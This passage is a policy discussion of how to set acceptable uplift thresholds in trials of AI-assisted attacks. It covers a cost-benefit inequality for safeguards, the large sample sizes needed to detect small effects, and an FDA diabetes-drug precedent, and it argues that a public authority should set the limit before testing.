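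The choice is partly a factual question about how much harm an effect would cause. Safeguards are worth their cost C if

N × Δp × H > C,

where N is the number of serious attempts at an attack, Δp is the increase in each attempt's chance of success and H is the harm from a success. With invented figures of ten attempts, $1 billion in harm and $10 million in costs, safeguards are worthwhile if AI raises the chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.1% would take about 750,000 people per group.

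For the worst harms, the smallest effect that matters may therefore be far smaller than any trial can detect. If a developer designs its trial around a larger effect that it can detect, a negative result can rule out only large effects. The developer still needs other evidence, or safeguards, to address the smaller effects that matter.

The choice also depends on how much risk is acceptable and who bears it. Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set explicit uplift levels that trigger mandatory review. The FDA followed a similar process for diabetes drugs. In 2008, most of its advisers considered an upper limit between 1.2 and 1.4 reasonable. The agency then chose 1.3, with the looser limit of 1.8 before approval, and drug companies could argue against these limits but could not set their own.

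AI developers should have a say too, because they know what a test can measure and what safeguards cost. But they gain from a lenient limit, while most of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people. That is a strong reason to give the final decision to a public authority, which should set the limit before testing begins and publish its reasoning.
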